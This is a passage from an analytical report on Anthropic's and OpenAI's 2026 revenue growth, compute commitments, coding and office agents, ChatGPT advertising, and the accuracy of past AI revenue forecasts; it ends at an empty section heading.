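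Anthropic's recognised revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure was more than twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which covers the company's amended prospectus.

Quarterly totals are too coarse to compare with model releases, so the table uses run rates. Willison collected the figures for the end of 2025 through May 2026 from Anthropic's announcements. The July figure comes from market reports cited in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (郑, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. The October figure comes from *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

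| Date | Run rate | Approximate growth per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About $1 billion | – |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 20% |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | 37% |
| 6 April 2026 | Over $30 billion | 55% |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | 42% |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | 14% |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 8% |

The January 2025 figure is inferred from Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, which implies a run rate below $1.4 billion in February 2025. The growth rates are rough because several of the run rates are thresholds that Anthropic had already passed, and because the May figure has no exact date (the table assumes mid-May).

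Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 4 in May, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November. The fastest revenue growth in the table came in the two months after Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026. But Anthropic releases models so often that almost any month of fast growth would come soon after a launch, so the timing is weak evidence that the models caused the growth.

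Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from about 42% to about 14% between the middle of May and the end of July, even though the company had a newer and more expensive model, Fable 5, on sale by then. A new model is evidently not enough to keep revenue growing at the same pace.

### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, but the increase in Anthropic's quarterly revenue also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

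Price cuts can explain only a little of the slowdown. If Anthropic had not lost $600 million to price reductions and discounts, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and growth would have been 52%. Even that overstates the effect, because some customers bought more at the lower prices. Anthropic's run rate was also already growing much more slowly by the end of July, before its main price cuts in September.

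Mowshowitz blames the models, citing the unpopular versions of Opus (4.7, 4.8 and 5), the strength of OpenAI's Astra and problems with data retention on Fable. This explanation fits the slowdown in the third quarter, but it fits the second quarter less well. Opus 4.8 was on sale by 29 May, when Willison used it to chart Anthropic's revenue, so at least two of the three unpopular models were available during a quarter in which revenue more than doubled. Customers may have taken a few months to move their work elsewhere. Or the second quarter's growth may have come mostly from companies whose employees were using agents for the first time, as Uber's were in the spring. Those companies would have bought more from Anthropic even if they disliked the latest model.

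The claim that customers use less AI in the summer is harder to believe, because that should have affected OpenAI too. But OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the same quarter, after a period of slower growth.

Some rival models mentioned in news reports came out too late to affect the quarter's revenue. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon outperforms Claude Opus 5.5 on several tests, but Google released Carbon on 28 October, four weeks after the quarter ended.

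A shortage of computing capacity could also have limited sales. Deutscher reports that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its capacity for the summer of 2026 depended largely on forecasts from 2025. Demand was higher than expected, and the company spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, roughly half of its computing and infrastructure bill for that period. This extra expense was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed.

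A company that pays a premium for extra computers probably has more work than its existing ones can handle. However, Anthropic uses computers both to serve customers and to develop new models, and the $5.0 billion doesn't show which of the two lacked capacity. If Anthropic had to turn customers away, its third-quarter revenue understates demand for Claude.

Growth seems to have picked up in October. If July's sales were a twelfth of the $65 billion run rate, or $5.4 billion, then August and September together brought in about $11.5 billion, an annual pace of $69 billion. October's $81 billion run rate was 17% higher. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) calls the increase a "startling one-month surge", although the same filing warns that growth may slow sharply.

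The surge came just after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, priced 20% below Opus 5. If customers had only moved their existing work to the new model, Anthropic's revenue would have fallen. It rose, so they must have bought considerably more. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's record that a well-received model raises revenue, but it covers a single month. More computing capacity or the end of the summer could also have helped.

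### OpenAI's surge and stall

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter, from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the increase to stronger demand for OpenAI's recent models and business products. Revenue was nearly triple the year-earlier figure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 杨 (2026), *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*.

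Growth probably sped up towards the end of the quarter. If revenue had grown by the same percentage every month, September's run rate would have been about $45 billion, but OpenAI gave investors a figure close to $50 billion. GPT-6 Sol went on sale on 22 September, too late to add much to the quarter's recognised revenue. It could still have raised the run rate, which OpenAI calculates partly from recent usage.

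OpenAI ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. The *Wall Street Journal* reported these figures from anonymous sources, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The shortfall implies that OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion, or 25% growth in two months.

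Insiders largely blamed GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. Several early testers disliked it. One "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

But a model released in November can't explain why revenue failed to grow in October. A better explanation may be that OpenAI had no new flagship to sell, since it reportedly abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for that month. 郑 also reports that OpenAI, after a series of safety incidents, paused training, evaluation and other work with frontier models that involved using software tools. Whether customers didn't want the model OpenAI released or OpenAI went too long without releasing one, the explanation fits the view that a seller's revenue grows only while its models improve.

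Price cuts may have hidden some growth in use. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra cost 50% and 20% less per token than the models they replaced. If the average price OpenAI's customers paid fell by 20% over the two months, a flat run rate would mean they used 25% more tokens. Landymore notes that insiders attribute the stall to customers not spending more, but those customers could still have used more tokens.

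Quarterly revenue can also rise after the run rate has stopped rising. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, it will earn $12.5 billion that quarter, 25% more than in the third. The stall would reduce quarterly growth from almost 50% to 25% in the fourth quarter and to zero in the next. Commentators who look only at quarterly results could therefore miss the change until the spring of 2027.

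### New spending or switching

Adding the two companies' sales removes any customers who moved from one to the other.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 47% |
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | 49% |
| Both | $18.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 48% |

Customers spent $8.7 billion more with Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter than in the second. Anthropic's share of the total was 63% in both quarters. Some customers certainly switched between the two companies, but the moves in each direction must have nearly cancelled out. Such switching can't explain any of the growth in the total.

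The companies could have taken the $8.7 billion from other sellers instead. Exponential View's estimate of generative AI spending outside China comes to about $44 billion a quarter at the pace of June 2026. Subtracting Anthropic's and OpenAI's second-quarter sales leaves about $26 billion for everyone else. If the whole $8.7 billion had come from those other sellers, they would have lost about a third of their sales in three months. The comparison is rough because the estimate also counts AI developers' payments for training capacity. But a loss that large would have been hard to miss, so most of the $8.7 billion was probably new spending on AI.

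The two companies account for partner sales differently, so the $27.0 billion only approximates what customers paid. The growth rate is more reliable, as long as neither company changed its accounting or sold a very different share through partners from one quarter to the next.

The same comparison is less clear for the autumn. Anthropic's run rate was about $12 billion higher in October than in August and September. If OpenAI's stayed at $50 billion, the two companies' combined run rate grew by about 10%, from $119 billion to $131 billion, and all of the increase went to Anthropic.

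OpenAI's run rate in November was also about $12.5 billion below its plan, nearly the same amount as Anthropic's gain. This is consistent with customers choosing Anthropic instead of spending more with OpenAI. It could also be a coincidence, especially as OpenAI's plan may have been too optimistic and the figures end a month apart.

There is little evidence on other sellers in November. Forlini reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released that month, was taking market share on OpenRouter. Google's share could have risen because customers switched from other sellers or because the market grew, and OpenRouter covers too little of the market to show which. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, in December.

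### What happens when a new model comes out

Demirer and colleagues examined how use of existing models on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service changed when a new model was released. If the new model replaces existing ones, their use should fall as its use rises, but if it mostly serves new demand, their use should continue much as before.

New Sonnet models mostly replaced older ones and had little effect on the use of other companies' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and, later, xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 gained many users without any immediate drop in the use of rival models, so their early growth must have come mainly from new use or from work that customers had previously done outside OpenRouter.

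The Sonnet result seems to contradict Anthropic's revenue growth. If programmers only replaced one Sonnet with another at a similar price, Anthropic should have earned about the same after each launch. Instead, its revenue run rate rose about ninefold in 2025.

Both findings can be true if a better model makes use grow faster but doesn't cause a jump on the day of its release. Suppose customers use 100 million tokens a day of an old model, and their use is growing by 5% a month. They all switch to a new model and gradually trust it with more work, so growth rises to 15% a month.

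| Time after release | Daily use with the old model | Daily use with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 102 million | 107 million |
| Three months | 116 million | 152 million |
| Six months | 134 million | 231 million |

After two weeks, researchers would see the new model replace the old one almost token for token, and they could easily mistake the extra 5 million tokens for normal variation. After six months, customers would be using over 70% more tokens than they would have with the old model. But by then Anthropic would have released another model or two and other things would have changed, so researchers would find it very hard to show which release caused the increase.

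Across the wider market in 2025, customers also switched models often while total spending grew. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first on OpenRouter at some point during the year, and a leading model typically kept first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December had accounted for 20% of use four months earlier.

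In any given month, more than half of the businesses on Microsoft's service used only one model, and most of the rest sent more than 90% of their use to one model. When a business that relies so heavily on one model changes its main model, nearly all its spending moves at once, which could make any one seller's revenue far less stable than total spending. The data end in June 2025, before Microsoft offered Anthropic's models, so they don't measure how many businesses switched between Claude and OpenAI's models or divided their work between the two.

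The study measured tokens on services that mostly serve software developers, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue also includes subscriptions and large business contracts. The study is good evidence about who loses usage when a new model arrives, but the companies' sales are better evidence about total spending, and they point clearly to growth in the third quarter of 2026. Model quality seems to affect total spending too, but its effect on which seller grows is much easier to see. OpenAI's growth sped up and Anthropic's slowed when customers preferred OpenAI's models, and the positions reversed within weeks in the autumn.

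### What the companies owe if demand falls short

Both companies have promised to pay for far more computing than their current revenue would cover. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in the prospectus it filed on 2 November and $900.9 billion in a later filing, about eleven times its annualized revenue (run rate) in October. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion, fifteen times its run rate.

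These totals cover many years, so they are much larger than what either company owes soon. Anthropic's payments run over the next two decades, Rijo reports. According to EconoTimes, $451.6 billion, half of the total, is due by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's October run rate.

Anthropic could cover part of a shortfall from its reserves. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and raised another $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. The table shows how much of this $228 billion would be left at the end of 2030 if Anthropic paid its computing commitments and had no other costs.

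| Annual revenue from November 2026 | Total revenue to the end of 2030 | Computing commitments | Reserves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $81 billion | $338 billion | $452 billion | $114 billion |
| Falls by a quarter, to $61 billion | $253 billion | $452 billion | $29 billion |
| Falls by half, to $41 billion | $169 billion | $452 billion | None, and a $55 billion shortfall |

Salaries, cloud partners' commissions and other costs would use up much of what remains in the first two rows. Anthropic could therefore probably survive several years without growth, but not a lasting fall in revenue of 25% or more, unless it raised more money or renegotiated its contracts. If its revenue kept growing by 8% a month, it would reach $108 billion a year in about four months, enough to cover the average computing payment.

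Some commitments are easier to leave than others. Under terms disclosed in May, Anthropic's contract to rent computing capacity from SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. Giving notice at the end of October 2026 would have cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion, instead of almost $39 billion for the remaining 31 months. The contract was worth up to $45 billion in May, but by November Deutscher put Anthropic's deal with SpaceX at more than $100 billion, so the companies have evidently expanded it and may have changed the exit clause too.

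The commitments are also growing quickly. Anthropic's purchase commitments, which do not include all of its leases, grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Deutscher. Its commitment to Google's cloud service rose by almost $7 billion in the week between two versions of its prospectus. Anthropic has to order capacity more than a year before it knows how much it will sell. It pays extra or loses sales if it orders too little, as it did for the summer of 2026, and it pays for computers that earn less than they cost if it orders too much.

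OpenAI has less room for error because it already spends much more than it earns. Its adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third. 杨 describes this as a narrower loss, but the percentage fell because revenue grew quickly, and the loss in dollars rose from about $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to reporting cited by Forlini, and has about $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. It has also struggled to complete a $20 billion fundraising round, even after reducing its target.

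If OpenAI can't pay for everything it has ordered, its suppliers will bear some of the loss. When investors learned in October that its run rate was $50 billion rather than $70 billion, shares in the chipmakers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by 3% to 4% in a day. Broadcom was reportedly in early talks to borrow $50 billion to help OpenAI pay for custom chips, and Nvidia was considering guaranteeing $250 billion of financing for OpenAI's data centres. Nvidia would then have to repay OpenAI's lenders if OpenAI could not, just when weak demand for AI was also reducing Nvidia's chip sales.

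## Whether new kinds of product keep adding demand

Anthropic and OpenAI have ordered far more computing than their current sales can pay for, so they need customers to find new uses for AI. Optimists expect this to happen in stages. A better model makes a new kind of product possible, and sales of that product rise quickly and then level off. By then, a still better model has made the next product possible. Chatbots came first and coding agents second, and agents for office work may be third.

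Even if new kinds of product keep adding demand, percentage growth in spending slows unless each new product is bigger than the last. Suppose one new kind of product arrives each year and each levels off at $20 billion of annual sales. Total spending rises from $20 billion to $40 billion, $60 billion and then $80 billion, so its growth rate falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%. For spending to double every year, each new product would have to sell as much as all the earlier ones combined.

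A new product supports the optimists' argument only if it passes three tests:

- Earlier models could not have supported it. Otherwise, something other than progress in AI explains its sales.
- The spending is additional. If customers pay for the product by cancelling another AI service, total spending on AI doesn't rise. Money taken from wages or ordinary software budgets does raise it.
- The spending lasts after customers have finished experimenting.

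### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub Copilot began in 2021 as autocomplete, suggesting the next few lines of code for the programmer to accept or ignore. Contrary Research reports that these suggestions helped developers finish tasks 55% faster on average, but until late 2024 Copilot could not coordinate changes across several files.

A coding agent takes a description of a bug or a new feature and does the whole job itself, editing as many files as it needs. The programmer sees the result at the end, so one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a useless agent useful. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time.

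That calculation is too pessimistic for code, because a failed test lets the agent find and fix its mistake. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) suggests that programmers were the first to adopt agents partly because code is easier to check than most other office work.

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model it ran on. OpenAI followed in April with the first version of Codex, a similar command-line tool for programmers. Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. From January to March, it had less than a quarter as many users as Claude Code, according to 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). The article attributes this to weaker models and an unfinished product that worked poorly on Windows.

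In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 on an index of model intelligence, and a desktop app for managing several agents at once. By June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. The model and the app arrived together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. But OpenAI had earlier copied the basic idea of Claude Code without attracting many users, which suggests that coding agents pass the first test.

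### Sales of coding agents

Claude Code's sales grew very fast for about a year. The 2025 figures in the table are estimates from Sacra's *Anthropic's ChatGPT*. Quartz reported that Anthropic announced the February 2026 figure and said it had more than doubled since the start of the year. The later figures come from DoNews, which took those for July and August from the data company TickerTrends.

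| Date | Claude Code's run rate |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $17.5 million |
| July 2025 | $400 million |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion |
| End of March 2026 | Over $6 billion |
| End of April 2026 | Over $10 billion |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion |
| 27 July 2026 | $14.4 billion |
| 10 August 2026 | $15.1 billion |

Claude Code's own sales account for a little under a quarter of the increase in Anthropic's run rate between February and the end of July. Programmers also use Claude through other companies' products, and Anthropic doesn't publish its total revenue from coding.

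The best known of those products is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. According to The Decoder, its annual revenue rose from $100 million at the start of 2025 to more than $2 billion about a year later. It had reportedly reached $2.7 billion by mid-2026. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion and now includes it in an AI segment that had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter. At its mid-year pace, Cursor would have brought in only about $0.7 billion of that, so most of it must have come from elsewhere, such as computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google.

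Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is smaller but growing quickly. Its run rate rose from nearly $900 million in September 2026 to more than $1.4 billion by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition's Latest Financing Sets Valuation at $78 Billion* (2026).

OpenAI publishes Codex's user numbers but not its sales. It reported 20 million weekly Codex users in August, but by then the count included users of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Many of these people probably used subscriptions they already had. Some of the new use was evidently bringing in money, since CNBC figures cited by DoNews show that OpenAI's annualized business revenue had grown by about 50% since the start of the quarter, compared with 35% for the whole company.

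Most of the spending on Claude Code seems to be additional. Its run rate rose by about $12.6 billion between February and August. Some programmers said they were cancelling Cursor in favour of Claude Code, but Cursor's run rate was only about $2 billion in February, and it kept growing. Dropping Copilot wouldn't have freed up much money either, since a Copilot Business subscription costs $228 a year, while a typical Uber engineer was using $1,800 to $3,000 of AI. Some customers may have switched from buying Claude by the token to using Claude Code, so the new spending may be less than the product's growth.

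Whether the spending will last is less certain. Claude Code's run rate barely changed during July, and its sales rose only 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August compared with the previous four. Codex grew by 20.8% over the same period, by TickerTrends' measure. DoNews argues that Claude Code had already won over the programmers who were easiest to persuade. Competition is at least as good an explanation, since Codex was still growing quickly. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* also found revenue surging that summer at Cognition and several other makers of AI applications.

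Changing suppliers can be harder than buyers expect. Quartz cites a survey by the software company Zapier in which 90% of executives believed they could switch AI vendors within a few weeks, but only 42% of those who had tried said the switch went smoothly. This difficulty may help each seller keep its customers for a while, though it doesn't seem to guarantee growth, judging by Claude Code's July figures.

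### How one payment becomes revenue at several companies

Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $20, Cursor spends $15 of it on Claude tokens, and Anthropic, which rents some of its computing from SpaceX, spends $5 of that there. The three companies would report $20, $15 and $5 of revenue, or $40 in total, although the only customer outside the chain paid $20. SpaceX now owns Cursor, so $25 of the $40 would fall within SpaceX's AI segment unless its accountants removed the overlap.

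The overlap was once large for Anthropic. In Cursor's early days, its purchases made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee's account in 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. Cursor also lost money on its sales, so its investors covered part of what it paid Anthropic.

Claude Code made this arrangement more uncomfortable for Cursor. In *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, ethanding points out that Cursor paid Anthropic's list price for tokens while Anthropic sold Claude Code to the same programmers. The Decoder reports that Cursor estimated a $200 Claude Code subscription could consume up to $5,000 of computing a month, though outsiders don't know what that computing costs Anthropic.

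Cursor responded by building its own model, Composer, on top of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When a programmer uses Composer instead of Claude, Cursor still receives its $20 but Anthropic receives nothing. Anthropic's revenue falls, and so does the total the companies report, even though the programmer spends as much as before.

### Office work, security and science

Agents for office work are the most obvious candidate for the next large product category. Anthropic's version, Claude Cowork, can read files, operate applications and carry out multi-step tasks without showing the user any code. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026 and said in its prospectus that people adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage.

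Codex has also spread beyond programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that other knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users in June 2026, and that their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as developers'. They mostly used it to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. AI products that do this work need models that can operate ordinary software reliably, so they probably pass the first test.

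So far, however, office workers spend little. Rijo reports that people who use Anthropic's enterprise plan for work other than coding average less than $75 a month, compared with $150 to $250 for a typical Uber engineer. Anthropic would need almost 17 million office users at $75 a month to match Claude Code's August run rate. Sacra reports that the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. At $75 a month each, they would bring Anthropic about $423 million a year, less than 3% of Claude Code's run rate.

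Some of that spending won't be additional. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork into its ordinary Claude app, so existing subscribers can delegate some office tasks within their flat fee. The category is also less than a year old, so it's too early to know whether customers will keep paying.

Cybersecurity probably depends even more on recent models, because finding an unknown flaw in a large program takes long and careful analysis. Anthropic offers business customers a test version of Claude Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in their code and proposes fixes. It also sells Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but different safeguards, to approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences. These restrictions limit sales regardless of demand. Anthropic hasn't published revenue for either product, and a company might pay for them by spending less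 on other security tools.

AI can help produce impressive scientific results without large bills. In one Anthropic project, about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. They used 210 million tokens, which would have cost $10,500 even if all of them had been output tokens at Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million. Research institutions would have to run more than a million such searches a year for their spending to match Claude Code's sales.

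### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Revenue from them had reached a $1 billion run rate by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, put the run rate at $3 billion.

This is fast growth for a new business, but better models are not the main reason for it. Advertising revenue depends on how many people use a service, how many advertisements they see and what advertisers pay for each one. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a $3 billion run rate is about $3 per user per year. OpenAI could have put the same advertisements beside answers from its 2023 models. Better models help mainly by keeping users from leaving for a rival.

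Advertisers are paying to reach ChatGPT's users, and many of them probably moved the money from their search or social media budgets, so it isn't additional spending on AI in the usual sense either. OpenAI can still use the revenue to pay for computing, and advertising lets it offer a free service to people who would never subscribe.

The $3 billion run rate may not last. It was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season, and Friar's figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that some advertising agencies complained in August that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT. They may not renew their campaigns if results don't improve. Even at $3 billion, advertising would be only about 6% of OpenAI's November run rate.

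### Products that failed

A more capable model does not guarantee that a new product will sell. One well-known failure is the AI Pin, a small device that people wore on their clothes and spoke to instead of using a phone. Its maker, Humane, launched it in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month and hoped to sell 100,000 within a year. By August it had shipped only about 10,000, and customers were returning pins faster than Humane was selling them, The Verge reported. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month.

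Capability was one cause, because the AI Pin was slow and often gave wrong answers. But a faster, more accurate version would still have competed with phones, which nearly every customer already carried and which could run ChatGPT at no extra cost. The deeper problem was therefore probably that people did not need the device, and its price made this worse.

OpenAI launched its web browser, Atlas, in October 2025 and began withdrawing it on 9 July 2026, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, introduced ChatGPT Work and moved Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app. Atlas was free to download, so price can't have been the obstacle. The timing suggests that OpenAI no longer saw a need for a separate browser once its main app could do more of the same work. If so, better models and agents made Atlas less useful.

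Codex had a poor first year because it wasn't good enough yet. Programmers wanted a coding agent, as Claude Code's sales showed, and they started using Codex in large numbers once it improved. Better models can make a product like that succeed, but they would have done much less for the AI Pin.

### How much revenue comes from new categories

Coding agents brought in very little money in 2024. Claude Code did not exist yet, and Cursor's annualized revenue was only about $100 million at the end of the year. Interpolating between Claude Code's run rates gives revenue of roughly $7 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If sales stay at their August level, Claude Code will bring in about $11 billion for the year, around a fifth of what Anthropic is on course to earn.

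That leaves out Codex and the programming that customers do with Claude through other products. The table gives a wider range for Anthropic's and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. The low estimate counts only Claude Code and advertising, while the high one assumes coding brought in half of Anthropic's revenue and a quarter of OpenAI's. Half is plausible for Anthropic because programming made up nearly half of recent use in Demirer and colleagues' OpenRouter data, but the figure for OpenAI is a guess.

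| Third quarter of 2026 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Anthropic | $3.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Coding, OpenAI | Not counted | $2.5 billion |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $3.9 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Share of the two companies' revenue | 14% | 41% |

The high estimate includes some older uses, such as autocomplete and questions about code, so the true share is probably below 41%. Neither estimate includes office agents, because the companies don't report sales of these agents separately.

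Coding accounts for about 95% of the new revenue in the low estimate and 98% in the high one. Adding a million office users at $75 a month would raise the quarter's revenue by $225 million and lower coding's share of the low estimate to about 90%. Since 2024, therefore, one new category has clearly added a lot of spending, and several others might have.

Anthropic would need about $40 billion of extra annual revenue to grow by half from its October run rate. That is more than two and a half times Claude Code's August figure. If all of it came from office workers spending $75 a month, Anthropic would need 45 million more of them. At $250 a month, the upper end of what Uber's engineers typically spent, it would need 13.5 million more.

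## How forecasts of AI revenue since 2022 compare with results

Most of the best-known forecasts of AI companies' revenue for 2023 to 2025 were too low, some by a factor of more than three. But several forecasts for 2026 look too high.

### Forecasts that have come due

In late 2022 OpenAI told investors that it expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, according to *Exclusive-ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022). These were bold forecasts for a company that brought in $28 million in 2022. Some large venture capital firms had declined to invest that year because they doubted that OpenAI could compete with Google or justify a higher valuation.

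By August 2023 OpenAI was making more than $80 million in revenue a month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI on track to generate more than $1 billion revenue*. Fortune (2023) noted that this beat the figures OpenAI had given its shareholders. If sales didn't fall afterwards, OpenAI took in at least $400 million in the last five months of the year, twice the forecast for all of 2023.

Forecasts of OpenAI's 2025 revenue became more accurate as the year approached. Zafar (2024) wrote that it would be $4 billion if the company's plans worked out. Fortune (2024) reported that by September 2024 OpenAI was forecasting $11.6 billion. Its actual revenue was $13 billion, according to The Information.

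Outsiders also made forecasts. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest (2025) surveyed 421 people, who could predict the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI a year later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario that includes revenue figures for an imaginary leading AI company. Epoch AI (2025) extended OpenAI's recent growth to the end of 2025. Aschenbrenner (2024) made the highest forecast in *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that a single big technology company could plausibly reach an AI run rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026.

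The table compares forecast run rates only with actual run rates, and forecasts of a year's revenue only with actual revenue for that year. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Forecast | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2022 | Its revenue in 2023 | $0.2 billion | At least $0.4 billion | At least 2 |
| OpenAI, late 2022 | Its revenue in 2024 | $1 billion | About $3.7 billion | 3.7 |
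| Zafar, early 2024 | OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $4 billion | $13 billion | 3.3 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | One company's AI run rate, mid-2026 | $100 billion | About $60 billion | 0.6 |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | Its revenue in 2025 | $11.6 billion | $13 billion | 1.1 |
| AI Digest survey median, winter 2024–25 | Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
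| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Leading company's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's run rate, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Just over $20 billion | 1.0 |

The $3.7 billion for 2024 is OpenAI's own estimate from that September. The result compared with Aschenbrenner's forecast is Anthropic's run rate, which passed $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion by the end of July.

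When revenue grows this fast, a forecast can be wrong by a large ratio and still be off by only a few months. The three companies in the survey had a combined run rate of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed $16 billion about five months before the survey's deadline. Aschenbrenner's forecast may prove too early by slightly more than that. If Anthropic's run rate keeps growing by 8% a month, it will reach $100 billion in late January 2027, about seven months later than he forecast.

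### Scores that depend on the wording

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted a combined run rate of $17 billion for December 2025. The result was about $30.5 billion, and Cotra wrote in a post for Planned Obsolescence that she "completely bombed" the question. However, her prediction was very close to the companies' total revenue for 2025. OpenAI's $13 billion and the $4.6 billion that Sacra gives for Anthropic come to $17.6 billion.

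In any fast-growing industry, the run rate, which is current revenue expressed as an annual figure, is higher than the total for the past year. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* points out that the run rate of generative AI revenue in Exponential View's estimate was 1.6 times the total for the previous twelve months. Even a perfect forecast of that total would look much too low if it were compared with the run rate.

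The same mistake can make a forecast that was too high look too low. OpenAI projected $2.4 billion of advertising revenue for 2026, The Information reports, and by early December its advertising run rate was $3 billion. But the run rate did not reach $1 billion until the end of August. Even if advertising earned $1 billion a year for the seven months through August and $3 billion a year for the next four, it would bring in only about $1.6 billion, so OpenAI will almost certainly miss its projection by at least a third.

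Some forecasts are too vague to score. In the spring of 2026, the investor Elad Gil wrote in *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier* that many people thought Anthropic and OpenAI might "hit $100B of revenue" by the end of the year (Gil, 2026). He didn't make clear whether he meant each company or both together. Their combined run rate passed $100 billion by August, but neither company had reported $100 billion on its own by early December.

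### Why so many forecasts were too low

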